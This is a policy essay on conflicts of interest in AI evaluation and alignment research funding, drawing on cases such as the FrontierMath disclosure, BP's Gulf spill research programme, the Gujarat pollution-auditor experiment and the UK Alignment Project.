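Suppose an evaluator's brother is a senior manager at the developer. Transluce's minimum rule doesn't cover brothers, so Transluce would have to use its discretion. Under METR's test, the relationship clearly matters if the evaluator wrote the conclusions, and much less if the evaluator only fixed a bug in the testing software. The test can therefore cover ties that nobody thought to list, such as a job interview or a close friendship.

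METR has to imagine the outsider, which weakens the test. People whose friends and former colleagues work at Anthropic may find such ties too ordinary to worry about. METR could solve this cheaply by showing the written description to 20 people with no connection to AI and asking them. The test as quoted is also about staff, so it would miss a conflict affecting the whole organisation, such as METR's need for future access to a developer's models.

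Transluce's minimum rule has a different weakness. It applies only to the developer in which someone has an interest, so an evaluator with a large holding in Anthropic could assess an OpenAI model unless Transluce chose to step in.

Recusal works best when few people have a conflict and others can do the job. If an evaluator has six people who can test for a certain danger, and three of them have partners or job offers at the developer, recusal halves the team. If the whole organisation depends on the developer, everyone in it has the same conflict, and complete recusal means turning the work down.

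### The late disclosure of FrontierMath's funder

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI created to measure how capable AI models are. It doesn't test alignment, but it is a good example of what goes wrong when disclosure comes late.

OpenAI commissioned 300 of the FrontierMath problems and owns them. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions, except for a planned set of 50 whose solutions Epoch would withhold. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement.

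Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 without naming OpenAI. On December 20, OpenAI unveiled its o3 model and said it had solved 25% of the problems, when the previous best was 2%. Epoch thanked OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark" in its paper only after that announcement. The paper still didn't mention that OpenAI owned the problems and had access to the answers.

More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems. Many of them learned of OpenAI's role only in January 2025, through *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that this was a mistake and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch had told some of them that an AI lab was paying, but not which one. Besiroglu blamed the contract for the secrecy, and it does explain why Epoch didn't name OpenAI. But Epoch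 later acknowledged that the contract would have let it tell every contributor that an AI company was the sponsor, so the contract doesn't explain why many of them heard nothing.

The delay mattered because some of the mathematicians might have refused to take part, and they had already handed over their work when they found out. According to commenters on the post, some probably thought they were helping to warn the world about dangerous progress in AI. But a developer with access to a hard test can make progress faster by running it on many small experimental models and keeping whatever changes raise the score. Epoch had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the problems, but as Besiroglu described it, the agreement didn't rule out this use.

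Readers of the o3 announcement also didn't know that OpenAI had funded the math benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* notes that OpenAI used the score in its marketing. Epoch's lead mathematician thought the score was genuine, but said that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model independently. There is no evidence that OpenAI cheated, but readers who assumed that no developer had seen the test were more confident in the result than they should have been.

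Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to data before they start work, and to tell the public without waiting for someone to ask. By April 2026, Our World in Data (2026) stated OpenAI's funding in the notes to its chart of FrontierMath scores, where ordinary readers can see it.

The 50 problems with secret solutions are probably a better safeguard than any of these promises, because they let Epoch check a developer's score, though only roughly. A model that solves 25% of such problems would usually score between 13% and 37% on a set of 50, by chance. The check would probably catch a developer that had inflated its score from 5% to 25%, but not one that had inflated it from 20% to 25%. OpenAI also receives the text of these problems, so it could in theory have its own mathematicians solve them.

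### Experiments in which disclosure backfired

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. They were testing the common assumption that disclosure does some good and no harm.

In the experiment, 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University played a guessing game with six jars of coins, each worth between $10 and $30. Some students were advisers, who knew this range and could examine each jar closely. The others were estimators, who saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, received a written suggestion from an adviser, and then guessed the jar's value. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses, up to $5.

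In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two groups, they earned more when the estimator guessed too high, up to $5.50. One of these groups had to disclose the conflict of interest in large bold type directly under the suggestion. The jars were worth $18.16 on average, according to Cain's doctoral thesis of the same title.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
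|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus the adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between the guess and the suggestion | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

In an experiment by Cain and colleagues, advisers with a conflict of interest exaggerated more than twice as much when they had to disclose it. The researchers suggest that advisers may have felt freer to mislead people who had been warned, or may have exaggerated more because they expected estimators to discount their advice. Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4.00, but the gap between suggestions and estimators' guesses grew by only $2.47, an increase that could be due to chance. As a result, estimators made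 bigger errors. They also earned less, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

With disclosure, the estimators' average guess was $18.14, almost exactly the true average, though individual guesses were scattered widely around it. Students tended to undervalue the coins, so inflated advice pushed the average guess towards the truth. An estimator who sensibly discounted the advice could end up further from the right answer.

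A second experiment, with 261 participants, avoided this problem by using house prices, which participants estimated more accurately. Advisers kept the same partner for four rounds and wrote out the disclosure by hand. The four houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers suggested about $204,000 when their pay depended on accuracy, $236,000 with a hidden conflict and $255,000 with a disclosed one. So the finding that disclosure makes advisers exaggerate more doesn't depend on the coin jars.

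In another test, 112 students answered factual questions after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some were warned that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The students' answers shifted strongly toward the suggestions, and the warnings made no significant difference.

Other researchers have found that disclosure can help under some conditions, and *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) describes three such studies. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when listeners learned how good the advice had been and advisers could gain a reputation. Church and Kuang found a similar benefit when listeners could punish bad advice, and Sah found one when advisers worked under a strong norm of putting clients first.

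Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made dishonesty too easy to detect. Koch and Schmidt, for example, gave advisers such a narrow range for the true value that any advice outside it was obviously a lie. Real experts with a conflict of interest usually believe what they say, and nobody can prove otherwise. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the criticism is specific and seems fair. Reputation doesn't fully solve the problem either. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, studied advisers who had reputations to protect and concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make matters worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

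Alignment research partly resembles both kinds of experiment. Other teams can rerun a test on an open model, so a researcher who exaggerates risks being found out, as in Koch and Schmidt's study. But rerunning the test wouldn't expose a defensible choice of prompts that happened to suit the funder. Few researchers with a grant earn money directly from other people's mistakes, as the advisers in the experiments did, so there is little reason to expect disclosure to double the bias in their papers.

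Readers' difficulty in discounting advice is more likely to carry over. Someone who learns that a company sponsored a drug trial can at least look up Cochrane's estimate of how much sponsorship matters on average. Nobody has produced such an estimate for alignment research, so a reader who sees "funded by Anthropic" under a paper has to guess. Some will ignore the label and others will dismiss good work. *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) reports six experiments in which people penalised advisers for disclosing a conflict of interest even when the advice was good. This is unfair to honest advisers, but it may usefully discourage some researchers from forming ties that they expect to lose trust by declaring.

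### The philosophers' letter

Philosophers began a similar argument about AI money in 2026. Cailin O'Connor, who worked on the studies of industrial distraction and social media research, and Craig Callender, another philosopher of science, wrote an open letter calling on philosophy journals to make authors disclose ties to industry. About 170 people had signed it when *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up* (O'Connor and Callender, 2026) appeared. It explains that philosophy never developed such rules because little private money used to reach the field. AI companies now fund philosophers through labs, centres, fellowships and consulting.

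According to the extracts in Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest in publications* (2026), the proposed disclosures cover jobs, consulting, grants and investments. They also include unpaid ties, such as free access to data or models and close personal relationships with a company's employees. METR's free tokens would count, as would many marriages and friendships in AI safety.

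An obvious objection is that philosophy doesn't need disclosure or recusal. Readers of a drug trial have to trust that the researchers reported their data honestly, but readers of a philosophical argument can see all of it on the page. If the premises are true and the conclusion follows, it makes no difference who paid the author.

Kumar (2026), in *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, rejects this objection despite being enthusiastic about AI. Kumar accepts that funding can't make a sound argument unsound. But authors also choose which question to ask, which objections to discuss at length and which to dismiss in a sentence, and readers can't see how they made those choices. A philosopher with a developer's grant might argue soundly that chatbots can be good company for lonely people, and a reader might not notice that the philosopher never asks whether the developer should design chatbots to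 keep those people talking.

The case for disclosure is stronger when officials or journalists rely on a paper than when only specialists read it, because specialists can often supply objections that the paper leaves out. This also applies to technical alignment papers.

Kumar still thinks the letter has the wrong target. He argues that most work in AI ethics is critical of AI, partly because critical papers are easier to publish and grants go to people who find problems, and that a few philosophers with industry money may make the field more balanced. He is more worried about the Mellon Foundation, which dominates funding for the humanities and favours work on social justice. Callender replied that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had a large effect through a small minority of researchers, because lobbyists could quote them to lawmakers. Both may be right, since most of a field can be critical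 of an industry while the few papers that reach lawmakers favour it. If Kumar is right about Mellon, that is a reason to disclose foundation grants as well. Kumar does so, naming the John Templeton Foundation as a supporter of the essay.

Other philosophers worried about the burden of disclosure and the restrictions that might follow. Patrick Lin, who signed the letter, asked whether authors would have to declare every conference trip a company had paid for, and doubted that anyone could reconstruct 20 years of them. Daniel Greco, who does contract work for an AI company, was happy to disclose it but asked whether journals might later refuse to review industry-funded papers, as some did with tobacco-funded ones. Callender answered that the letter asks only for transparency, and pointed to options between disclosure and a ban. The University of California, for example, allows researchers to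 take tobacco money only after a special review. A university could treat developers' grants the same way, with a committee checking the publication terms before anyone signs.

### Why disclosure leaves the agenda unchanged

A good declaration helps readers decide when to examine research more closely, and it is most useful when it is specific. "OpenAI supported this benchmark" is much less informative than "OpenAI owns these problems and has seen most of the answers", because readers can see from the second statement what could have gone wrong and what check would settle it.

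However, even perfect disclosure can't correct industrial selection. In the earlier worked example, a manufacturer paid researchers who used a weak test for harm, and 150 of the 200 studies came from them. If all 150 were labeled as funded by the manufacturer, disclosure would work very well for a careful reader, who could set them aside and look at the other 50, of which 40 found the harm.

Now suppose the manufacturer stops paying just as those researchers retire. Most of the newcomers learned the weak test from them but have never taken the manufacturer's money, so they have nothing to declare. The manufacturer still influences the field through that test, even though the labels have disappeared.

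Funding disclosures also appear only on research that somebody has done. If Coca-Cola declared its funding on every paper it pays for about exercise, this would not produce more papers about sugar. Similarly, disclosures by AI developers would not produce a study of whether they keep their safety promises.

Disclosure can still help others fund the research that developers neglect. If alignment researchers declared their funding more fully than social media researchers have, a foundation could see much more easily which questions developers don't fund. It would then have to fund those questions itself.

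## Using developers' money without developers' control

Developers, as well as foundations, could pay for research that developers neglect, if someone else chose the projects. Many people think they should, because a company that creates a risk ought to pay for studying and reducing it, as pollution law often requires.

This principle covers only who should pay, not who should choose the research and judge the results. People often confuse the two questions. Drivers pay speeding fines, but that doesn't mean they should appoint the judges. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers wrote in *Science* that large technology companies and public funders should devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to problems such as safety. A company could meet that target entirely with projects its own managers had picked. A developer can also choose how to spend someone else's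 money, as OpenAI may have done with its 2023 grants, which Eric Schmidt largely funded.

An arm's-length fund separates the two roles, because its payers have no say over which projects it chooses or what the researchers publish. Few real funds meet this definition completely, so it helps to ask five things about each one:

- whether the law compels the payment
- how long the payer has committed itself
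- who appoints the people who choose the projects
- who owns the results and decides when to publish them
- what the payer can do if it dislikes the findings

### BP's money after the Gulf oil spill

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people, and oil poured from BP's well into the Gulf of Mexico for almost three months. A month after the explosion, BP promised $500 million over ten years for independent research on the spill's effects and on better ways to deal with spills. The money funded the Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative. According to *From Disaster to Understanding* (2021), a history written by insiders, the initiative began when BP's chief scientist telephoned Rita Colwell, a former director of the US National Science Foundation.

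BP recruited a panel of six scientists, including Colwell, to divide the money. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, objected in *BP Is Poised to Obstruct or Buy Scientific Research in the Gulf* that a panel BP had picked did not guarantee independence. The group wanted the National Academy of Sciences to distribute the money.

The US government then intervened, but not as the group had hoped. Scientific American's *White House stalls oil-slick research* reports that BP was about to invite proposals when the White House announced that it would consult state governors. The governors wanted all the money to go to universities in their own states, according to Inside Higher Ed, and one of BP's six scientists, an Australian, publicly regretted the governors' involvement. BP later appointed a board of ten, and Mississippi's governor complained that it had too few scientists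 from the Gulf. KUNC's *Quagmire of Bureaucracy Stifles Gulf Spill Research* (2011) reports that BP then let each of the five Gulf states appoint two more members. BP and the states signed an agreement ten months after BP's original promise.

The annotated contract that GoMRI (2015) published shows how much control BP gave up. BP appointed ten of the board's 20 members, and an alliance of the Gulf states appointed the other ten. Every member needed a strong scientific record, and none could be a BP employee or a political appointee. Without a consensus, decisions needed a two-thirds majority, or 14 votes, so BP's ten appointees could not have pushed a project through alone. Each research team had to certify that BP had played no part in designing its project.

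BP kept some influence over the board. It could remove any of its own appointees at any time without giving a reason. If the board couldn't agree on how to spend a year's money, BP no longer had to distribute that money through the programme, although it could consult the board and return the money to the programme later. Seven members could block a decision, so BP's appointees could in theory have caused such a deadlock.

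BP also had a veto over changes to the five research themes, and GoMRI's *Master Research Agreement* says that BP and the states jointly approved the content of each call for proposals. The veto mattered less because the original themes included damage to wildlife and public health, the subjects most likely to embarrass BP. A similar veto would do much more harm in an AI fund whose original themes left out, say, whether developers keep their safety promises.

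Researchers owned their results and could publish them without BP's approval. The main exception was that researchers who had asked BP for confidential information had to send BP a draft, and BP had 60 days to have that information removed. If BP didn't reply in time, the researchers could publish. A developer that reviews an evaluator's report could easily accept the same deadline.

BP could stop paying if the board judged the research to be poor, if the work didn't match the call for proposals, or if someone misused the money. Unwelcome findings were not a valid reason. But BP paid quarterly rather than handing over the $500 million in advance. If it raised one of the permitted complaints, the states had 90 days to resolve the problem "to BP's satisfaction", after which BP could end the agreement and design a new way to distribute the remaining money. A company that wanted to punish a finding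 might have found a pretext in these terms.

There is no sign that BP tried. The programme lasted its full ten years and awarded more than $410 million, in grants ranging from about $41,000 to $21 million. Outside experts reviewed the proposals, and administration took up about a tenth of the money. A well-run process doesn't prove that the findings were unbiased, though. A useful check would be to compare BP-funded studies with other studies of the same stretch of coast, much as Oostrom compared trials of the same two drugs.

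BP offered other scientists very different terms in the same year. Bresnahan (2010), in *BP accused of 'buying academic silence'*, reported that the company had hired more than a dozen scientists to help with its legal defence. Their contract barred them from publishing their work for BP, or discussing the data, for at least three years or until the government approved BP's plan for restoring the Gulf. BP replied that it "does not place restrictions on academics speaking about scientific data" (AFP, *BP accused of trying to silence science on spill*, 2010), but this is hard to reconcile with the reported contract. A biologist could have used BP's money to study the same marsh under either arrangement, but would have been free to publish under only one.

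The spill also produced a compulsory fund of the same size. To resolve criminal charges, BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, agreed to payments that gave the National Academy of Sciences $500 million for research, monitoring and education. The National Academies' *Who We Are* says the companies have no role in this programme, which is close to what BP's critics had asked for in 2010. The programme started only in 2013, but it will last until 2043, so it can study damage that takes decades to appear. It can spend about $17 million a year, compared with $50 million for BP's fund.

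### Vehicle exhaust and gambling

The Health Effects Institute has a different protection against its funders' influence. The US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle manufacturers set it up in 1980 to study the health effects of vehicle emissions, and agreed to split its core costs equally. One committee of scientists chooses the studies. A second committee, which has no part in choosing them, assesses the results, and the institute publishes that committee's comments alongside each study.

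The manufacturers would like research to find exhaust fairly harmless, while the agency needs evidence for its rules. Each pays half the institute's costs, so a bias in either direction would upset a major funder. This balance has helped the institute settle disputes. In the 1990s, industry groups attacked a Harvard study that had linked fine particles in the air of six US cities to earlier deaths, and demanded the raw data. Harvard gave the data to the institute, whose reanalysis in 2000 largely confirmed the finding.

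The arrangement also has weaknesses. Either side could stop paying, and the institute would then lose that side's money and the balance between the two. The institute avoids recommending policies, which probably helps it keep both funders but leaves others to argue over what its results mean for regulation.

Britain has moved from voluntary to compulsory industry funding for gambling research. Until 2025, gambling companies' licences required them to donate something each year towards research, prevention and treatment, but set no minimum, and some gave as little as £1. Most of the money went to one charity, GambleAware. In 2022 NHS England decided to stop taking the industry's money through the charity, partly because patients were uneasy about it.

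A statutory levy replaced the donations in April 2025. Companies now pay between 0.1% and 1.1% of what they win from their customers, depending on the type of business, and the government expected this to raise about £100 million a year. A fifth of it goes to research, which the public body UK Research and Innovation manages. Half goes to treatment, which the NHS arranges in England. NHS England is therefore spending gambling companies' money again, three years after it stopped accepting their donations, but the companies no longer decide how much to give or who receives it.

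The levy doesn't remove every conflict of interest. It raises more when gamblers lose more, so the clinics and researchers it funds depend on the losses they are trying to reduce. The government that runs it also collects billions of pounds a year in gambling taxes.

| Fund | Payment | Length | Who chooses the projects | What an unhappy payer can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health Effects Institute | Voluntary, split between industry and regulator | Open-ended | Scientists on an independent committee | Stop contributing |
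| BP's research programme | Voluntary promise, then a contract | 10 years | 20 scientists, half of them BP's appointees | End the agreement on certain grounds |
| National Academy's Gulf programme | Compulsory, from criminal cases | 30 years | The Academy | Nothing |
| British gambling donations | Compulsory, but with no minimum | Year by year | Mainly a charity | Give less, or give to another approved body |
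| British gambling levy | Compulsory, at a fixed rate | Until the law changes | A public research funder | Lobby for a lower rate |

Compulsion and independence don't always go together. BP's programme was voluntary, yet its contract protected researchers better than many company grants do.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

A related problem arises when a company must let an outsider check its safety but may hire the outsider itself. The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

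Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat had needed an audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to measure its pollution on three visits and report to the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for only three years in a row, and risked losing their certification if they filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper one at a typical plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

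The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half at random for a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, and nothing from the plant.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
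4. In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

To compare the two systems, the researchers also had the colleges repeat measurements at some plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit, where a plant would pass without seeming implausibly clean.

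| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants in the new one, so better firms joining the new system can't explain the improvement.

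About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The fall was mainly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. The likely reason is that plants only slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened to close or cut off plants in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

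The estimate for emissions is less certain than the one for reporting. It depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and it falls by almost half if the researchers cap the most extreme 1% of readings. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300, but stress that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

The experiment doesn't show that companies should never pay their auditors directly, because all four changes were introduced together and the sample was too small to test them separately. Some of them probably wouldn't work alone. If a central pool paid the auditors but plants still chose them, an auditor with a reputation for leniency would get more work. If auditors earned more but nobody repeated their measurements, they could keep the extra money without measuring more carefully.

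There is some evidence about which changes mattered. Pollution readings in the new system jumped when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old system after someone unexpectedly checked their work there. Neither comparison was randomised, but both suggest that checking the auditors accounted for much of the improvement.

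Evidence on the effect of payment alone comes from credit ratings, which estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. We would expect this if payment affects judgement, though the agencies may have differed in other ways.

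The experiment also didn't test whether plants would resist paying into the central pool. The researchers raised the money for it, so the plants got free audits. If the regulator had made the plants pay, they might have fought the scheme in court, as Gujarat's industry had already done with the old one.

### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, launched by the UK AI Security Institute in 2025, is the biggest test so far in AI of spending developers' money at arm's length. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Its backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, as well as Canadian and Australian public bodies, philanthropists and investors. Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project* reports that the first 60 projects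 came from eight countries.

OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the total. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not influence how the institute selects projects. The timing makes this more believable. Experts had already reviewed a large pool of proposals when OpenAI announced its grant, and the money let the institute fund more of them, so applicants in that round had no particular reason to write their proposals to please OpenAI.

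OpenAI also gives a good argument for funding research without choosing the projects. It thinks developers are best placed to do research that needs advanced models and a lot of computing power, but not much of the theoretical and exploratory work. Today's main methods may also fail as AI improves, in which case the world would need ideas that don't depend on them. A developer that picked every project itself would tend to pick ideas that fit its own plans.

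The Alignment Project does seem to fund research on safety by design, which developers' own programmes leave out. It supports fields such as complexity theory, game theory and cryptography, and two of its expert advisers praise its interest in mathematically provable guarantees. This is some evidence that developers' money supports different research when others choose the projects, although government money might have paid for such work anyway.

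The fund's greatest weakness is its short commitment, whereas BP's programme, despite its flaws, had a ten-year plan. *Government Technology* expected a second round in the summer of 2026, but the institute now considers a similar programme unlikely that year. Researchers with a one-off grant will soon need another funder, and the likely candidates include the developers.

Some developers also have links to the people who advise the fund. The UK AI Security Institute lists a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind among the advisers on its research focus. Another adviser, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Advising on a fund's direction is less worrying than choosing its grants, and both advisers may give excellent advice. But a strict arm's-length fund would keep its funders' directors and staff out of both roles, as BP's contract kept the company's employees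 off the board.

The institute has interests of its own. It advertises its "priority access to top models", which it could lose if developers became less cooperative. The British government also wants people to use AI. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, welcomed OpenAI's grant by calling trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" and arguing that alignment research tackles this barrier directly. A project that found a serious flaw in popular models would make the public trust them less, at least at first. Nothing suggests that the institute avoids such projects, but someone should check.

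The AI Safety Fund became less independent of its funders when it lost its outside administrator in 2025. The funders could restore some of that independence without spending more by letting a university or a government institute appoint the people who choose the grants.

### Auditors that the companies hire

The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, reports that six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by December 31, 2026. The pledge helps carry out a voluntary accord they signed with the White House in September.

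Each company will hire its own auditor, as in Gujarat's old system. The American arrangement is looser in some ways, because Gujarat's audits were compulsory and its auditors needed a licence from the regulator. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors' work has no deadline. The companies have until January 31, 2027, to put in place minimum standards for their internal controls, so an auditor may start a month before there are agreed standards to check against.

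We can't use the Gujarat figures to estimate how often AI auditors will mislead anyone. The auditors there were mostly unknown firms selling a cheap service to factories that only wanted the paperwork. A well-known AI evaluator would lose a great deal if it approved a model that then caused a disaster. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can discipline auditors better when there are only a few of them, but note that even very concentrated markets in the United States have failed to keep reporting reliable.

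Direct payment could also exclude some of the most independent auditors. METR refuses developers' money, so it could audit a developer only if it worked for free or someone else paid. A central pool might solve this problem, but METR would have to decide whether money from the pool still counted as developers' money.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a stricter system in which auditors see developers' confidential information and examine whole companies as well as individual models. They want auditors to disclose all financial relationships, and people who move between auditing and industry to observe a cooling-off period. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

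Given what happened in Gujarat, the most useful idea from Brundage and colleagues is a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", similar to the US body that oversees accounting firms. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They also want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public assessments of how good the audits are. Several of the proposal's many contributors work for evaluators such as METR, Transluce and Apollo Research, which could gain work from compulsory audits but would also have to submit to the checks.

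In a full version of the Gujarat system for AI, each developer might pay into a pool according to a fixed formula based, for example, on its spending on computing. An independent body would assign each developer an accredited auditor for three years, since learning how a company's systems work takes time. A second team would repeat a random fifth of the tests, and an auditor whose results were often too favourable would lose its accreditation.

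The repeat tests would be harder to interpret than those in Gujarat. Two colleges that measure the same chimney should get about the same number, but two competent teams might honestly disagree about whether a model is deceptive. The second team could first rerun the original test exactly, which would catch false or careless reporting, and then run a test of its own design, which could reveal a convenient choice of method.

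Six companies are too few to repeat the experiment by assigning some to each system, but developers run many tests on each model, and those could be assigned instead. For example, evaluators chosen and paid by the developer could run 30 tests, while evaluators chosen at random and paid the same fee by a pool ran another 30. Independent teams would then repeat all 60. Comparing how far each group's results differed from the repeats would show whether a developer's control over hiring and payment had made the results more favourable. To isolate the effect of payment, the pool could pay evaluators chosen by the developer to run 30 more tests.

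### A levy on developers

A levy would make developers' voluntary contributions mandatory. Similar charges exist or have been proposed, but for purposes other than safety research. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a "token tax" of perhaps 3% of the revenue AI companies earn from their models, which the government would redistribute as AI displaced workers. The EU charges the largest online platforms an annual fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income to cover the cost of supervising them under the Digital Services Act.

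A research levy could be small. If developers had combined AI sales of $50 billion a year, a rate of 0.1% would raise $50 million, as much as BP's programme planned to spend each year and more than the first round of the Alignment Project. A levy would also be fairer between companies. Under voluntary funding, a developer that contributes nothing can use the same published research as one that contributes millions.

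The government would still have to decide who chose the research, and governments have interests too. After the Gulf spill, involving the governors made BP's research board less dependent on BP, but it also gave a say to politicians who wanted the money for their own states' universities. A government that relies on AI companies for investment, tax revenue or military technology might prefer a research council that avoids embarrassing those companies. Involving parties that want different things, as the Health Effects Institute does, is a partial remedy. An AI fund's selectors could come from several countries, with some nominated by consumer groups or by insurers, which lose money when AI goes wrong.

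Developers could also gain control over a levy without interfering in individual grants. They could lobby for a lower rate after an unwelcome finding, ask for board seats because they pay the levy, or press for a definition of "safety research" that covers product reliability but not company conduct. A law could make this harder by fixing the rate for ten years, barring developers who pay the levy from the board, and requiring the fund to publish its scores for rejected proposals.

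The most serious objection is that forcing developers to pay takes years. In 2005, Parliament gave British ministers the power to impose a gambling levy, and they first used it in 2025. AI changes too quickly for alignment researchers to wait that long for funding. Companies can also challenge a charge after it becomes law. Meta and TikTok contested the EU's supervisory fee, and in September 2025 an EU court annulled the decisions that set their fees because the European Commission had used the wrong legal procedure to adopt its method for calculating them.

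Voluntary money can arrive much sooner, but the choice of recipients is often less independent. BP handed out about $50 million before its agreement with the states took effect. BP (2010) lists the early grants, which included $10 million each for the Florida Institute of Oceanography and the National Institutes of Health. Speed mattered because scientists needed samples while the oil was still in the water. Some AI research is similarly urgent, such as studying a dangerous ability that has just appeared in a new model.

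Developers could make their voluntary funding much more independent without any new law. Suppose a developer put $50 million into a trust to pay for five years of research, and a university or public body appointed the trustees. If a study in the second year embarrassed the developer, the developer could not take back the remaining money. It could refuse to renew, but if it had to decide two years before the money ran out, researchers would have time to find other funders. Apart from lost interest, the trust would cost the developer no more than five annual grants of $10 million, and it would give the developer better evidence that it doesn't control the research.

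A trust would work only for developers willing to set one up, and they are probably the ones least likely to punish researchers for their findings. A developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could choose not to set one up, and only a levy would make it pay.

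## What independent money can buy that developers' money cannot

If a developer can pay for research without controlling it, a philanthropist needs to know what a donation would add. Supporters of independent money claim that it makes results more believable, pays for work that developers won't fund, and supports a wider range of ideas, so that alignment methods don't all fail together. A donation can do one of these things without the others. For example, a foundation that pays for an audit the developer would have bought anyway makes that audit more credible but doesn't increase the number of audits.

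### Whether people trust independent results more

In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and eight colleagues published an experiment in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) on how doctors judge trials with different funders. NEJM Clinician reports that 269 of the 503 doctors they approached took part. Each doctor read short summaries of three trials of imaginary drugs, for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina. Kesselheim's team varied the quality of the trials by changing such things as their size, their length and whether they were blinded. The team also varied the funding statement. Some summaries named the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), some named a large drug company and some didn't mention funding. That made 27 possible summaries, according to Darrow (2012), in *When Do Doctors Discount Clinical Trial Results?*

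The doctors were good at telling strong trials from weak ones. But when trials were equally strong, they had less confidence in company-funded ones and were less willing to prescribe the drugs tested in them. They trusted NIH-funded trials most. The funder may not explain the whole difference, because the summaries with company funding also listed a financial tie between the lead author and the company.

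This worried Kesselheim's team, who thought a trial's methods should matter more than its funder. The journal's editor agreed in an editorial called "Believe the data". *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on NEJM's own blog, defended the doctors, arguing that even a full article can't include every choice that might have helped the sponsor. Oostrom's later work on unpublished psychiatric trials supports this argument, since a doctor can't detect such trials by reading a published one closely. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* also said some discount could be rational, but that it was unclear how large it should be.

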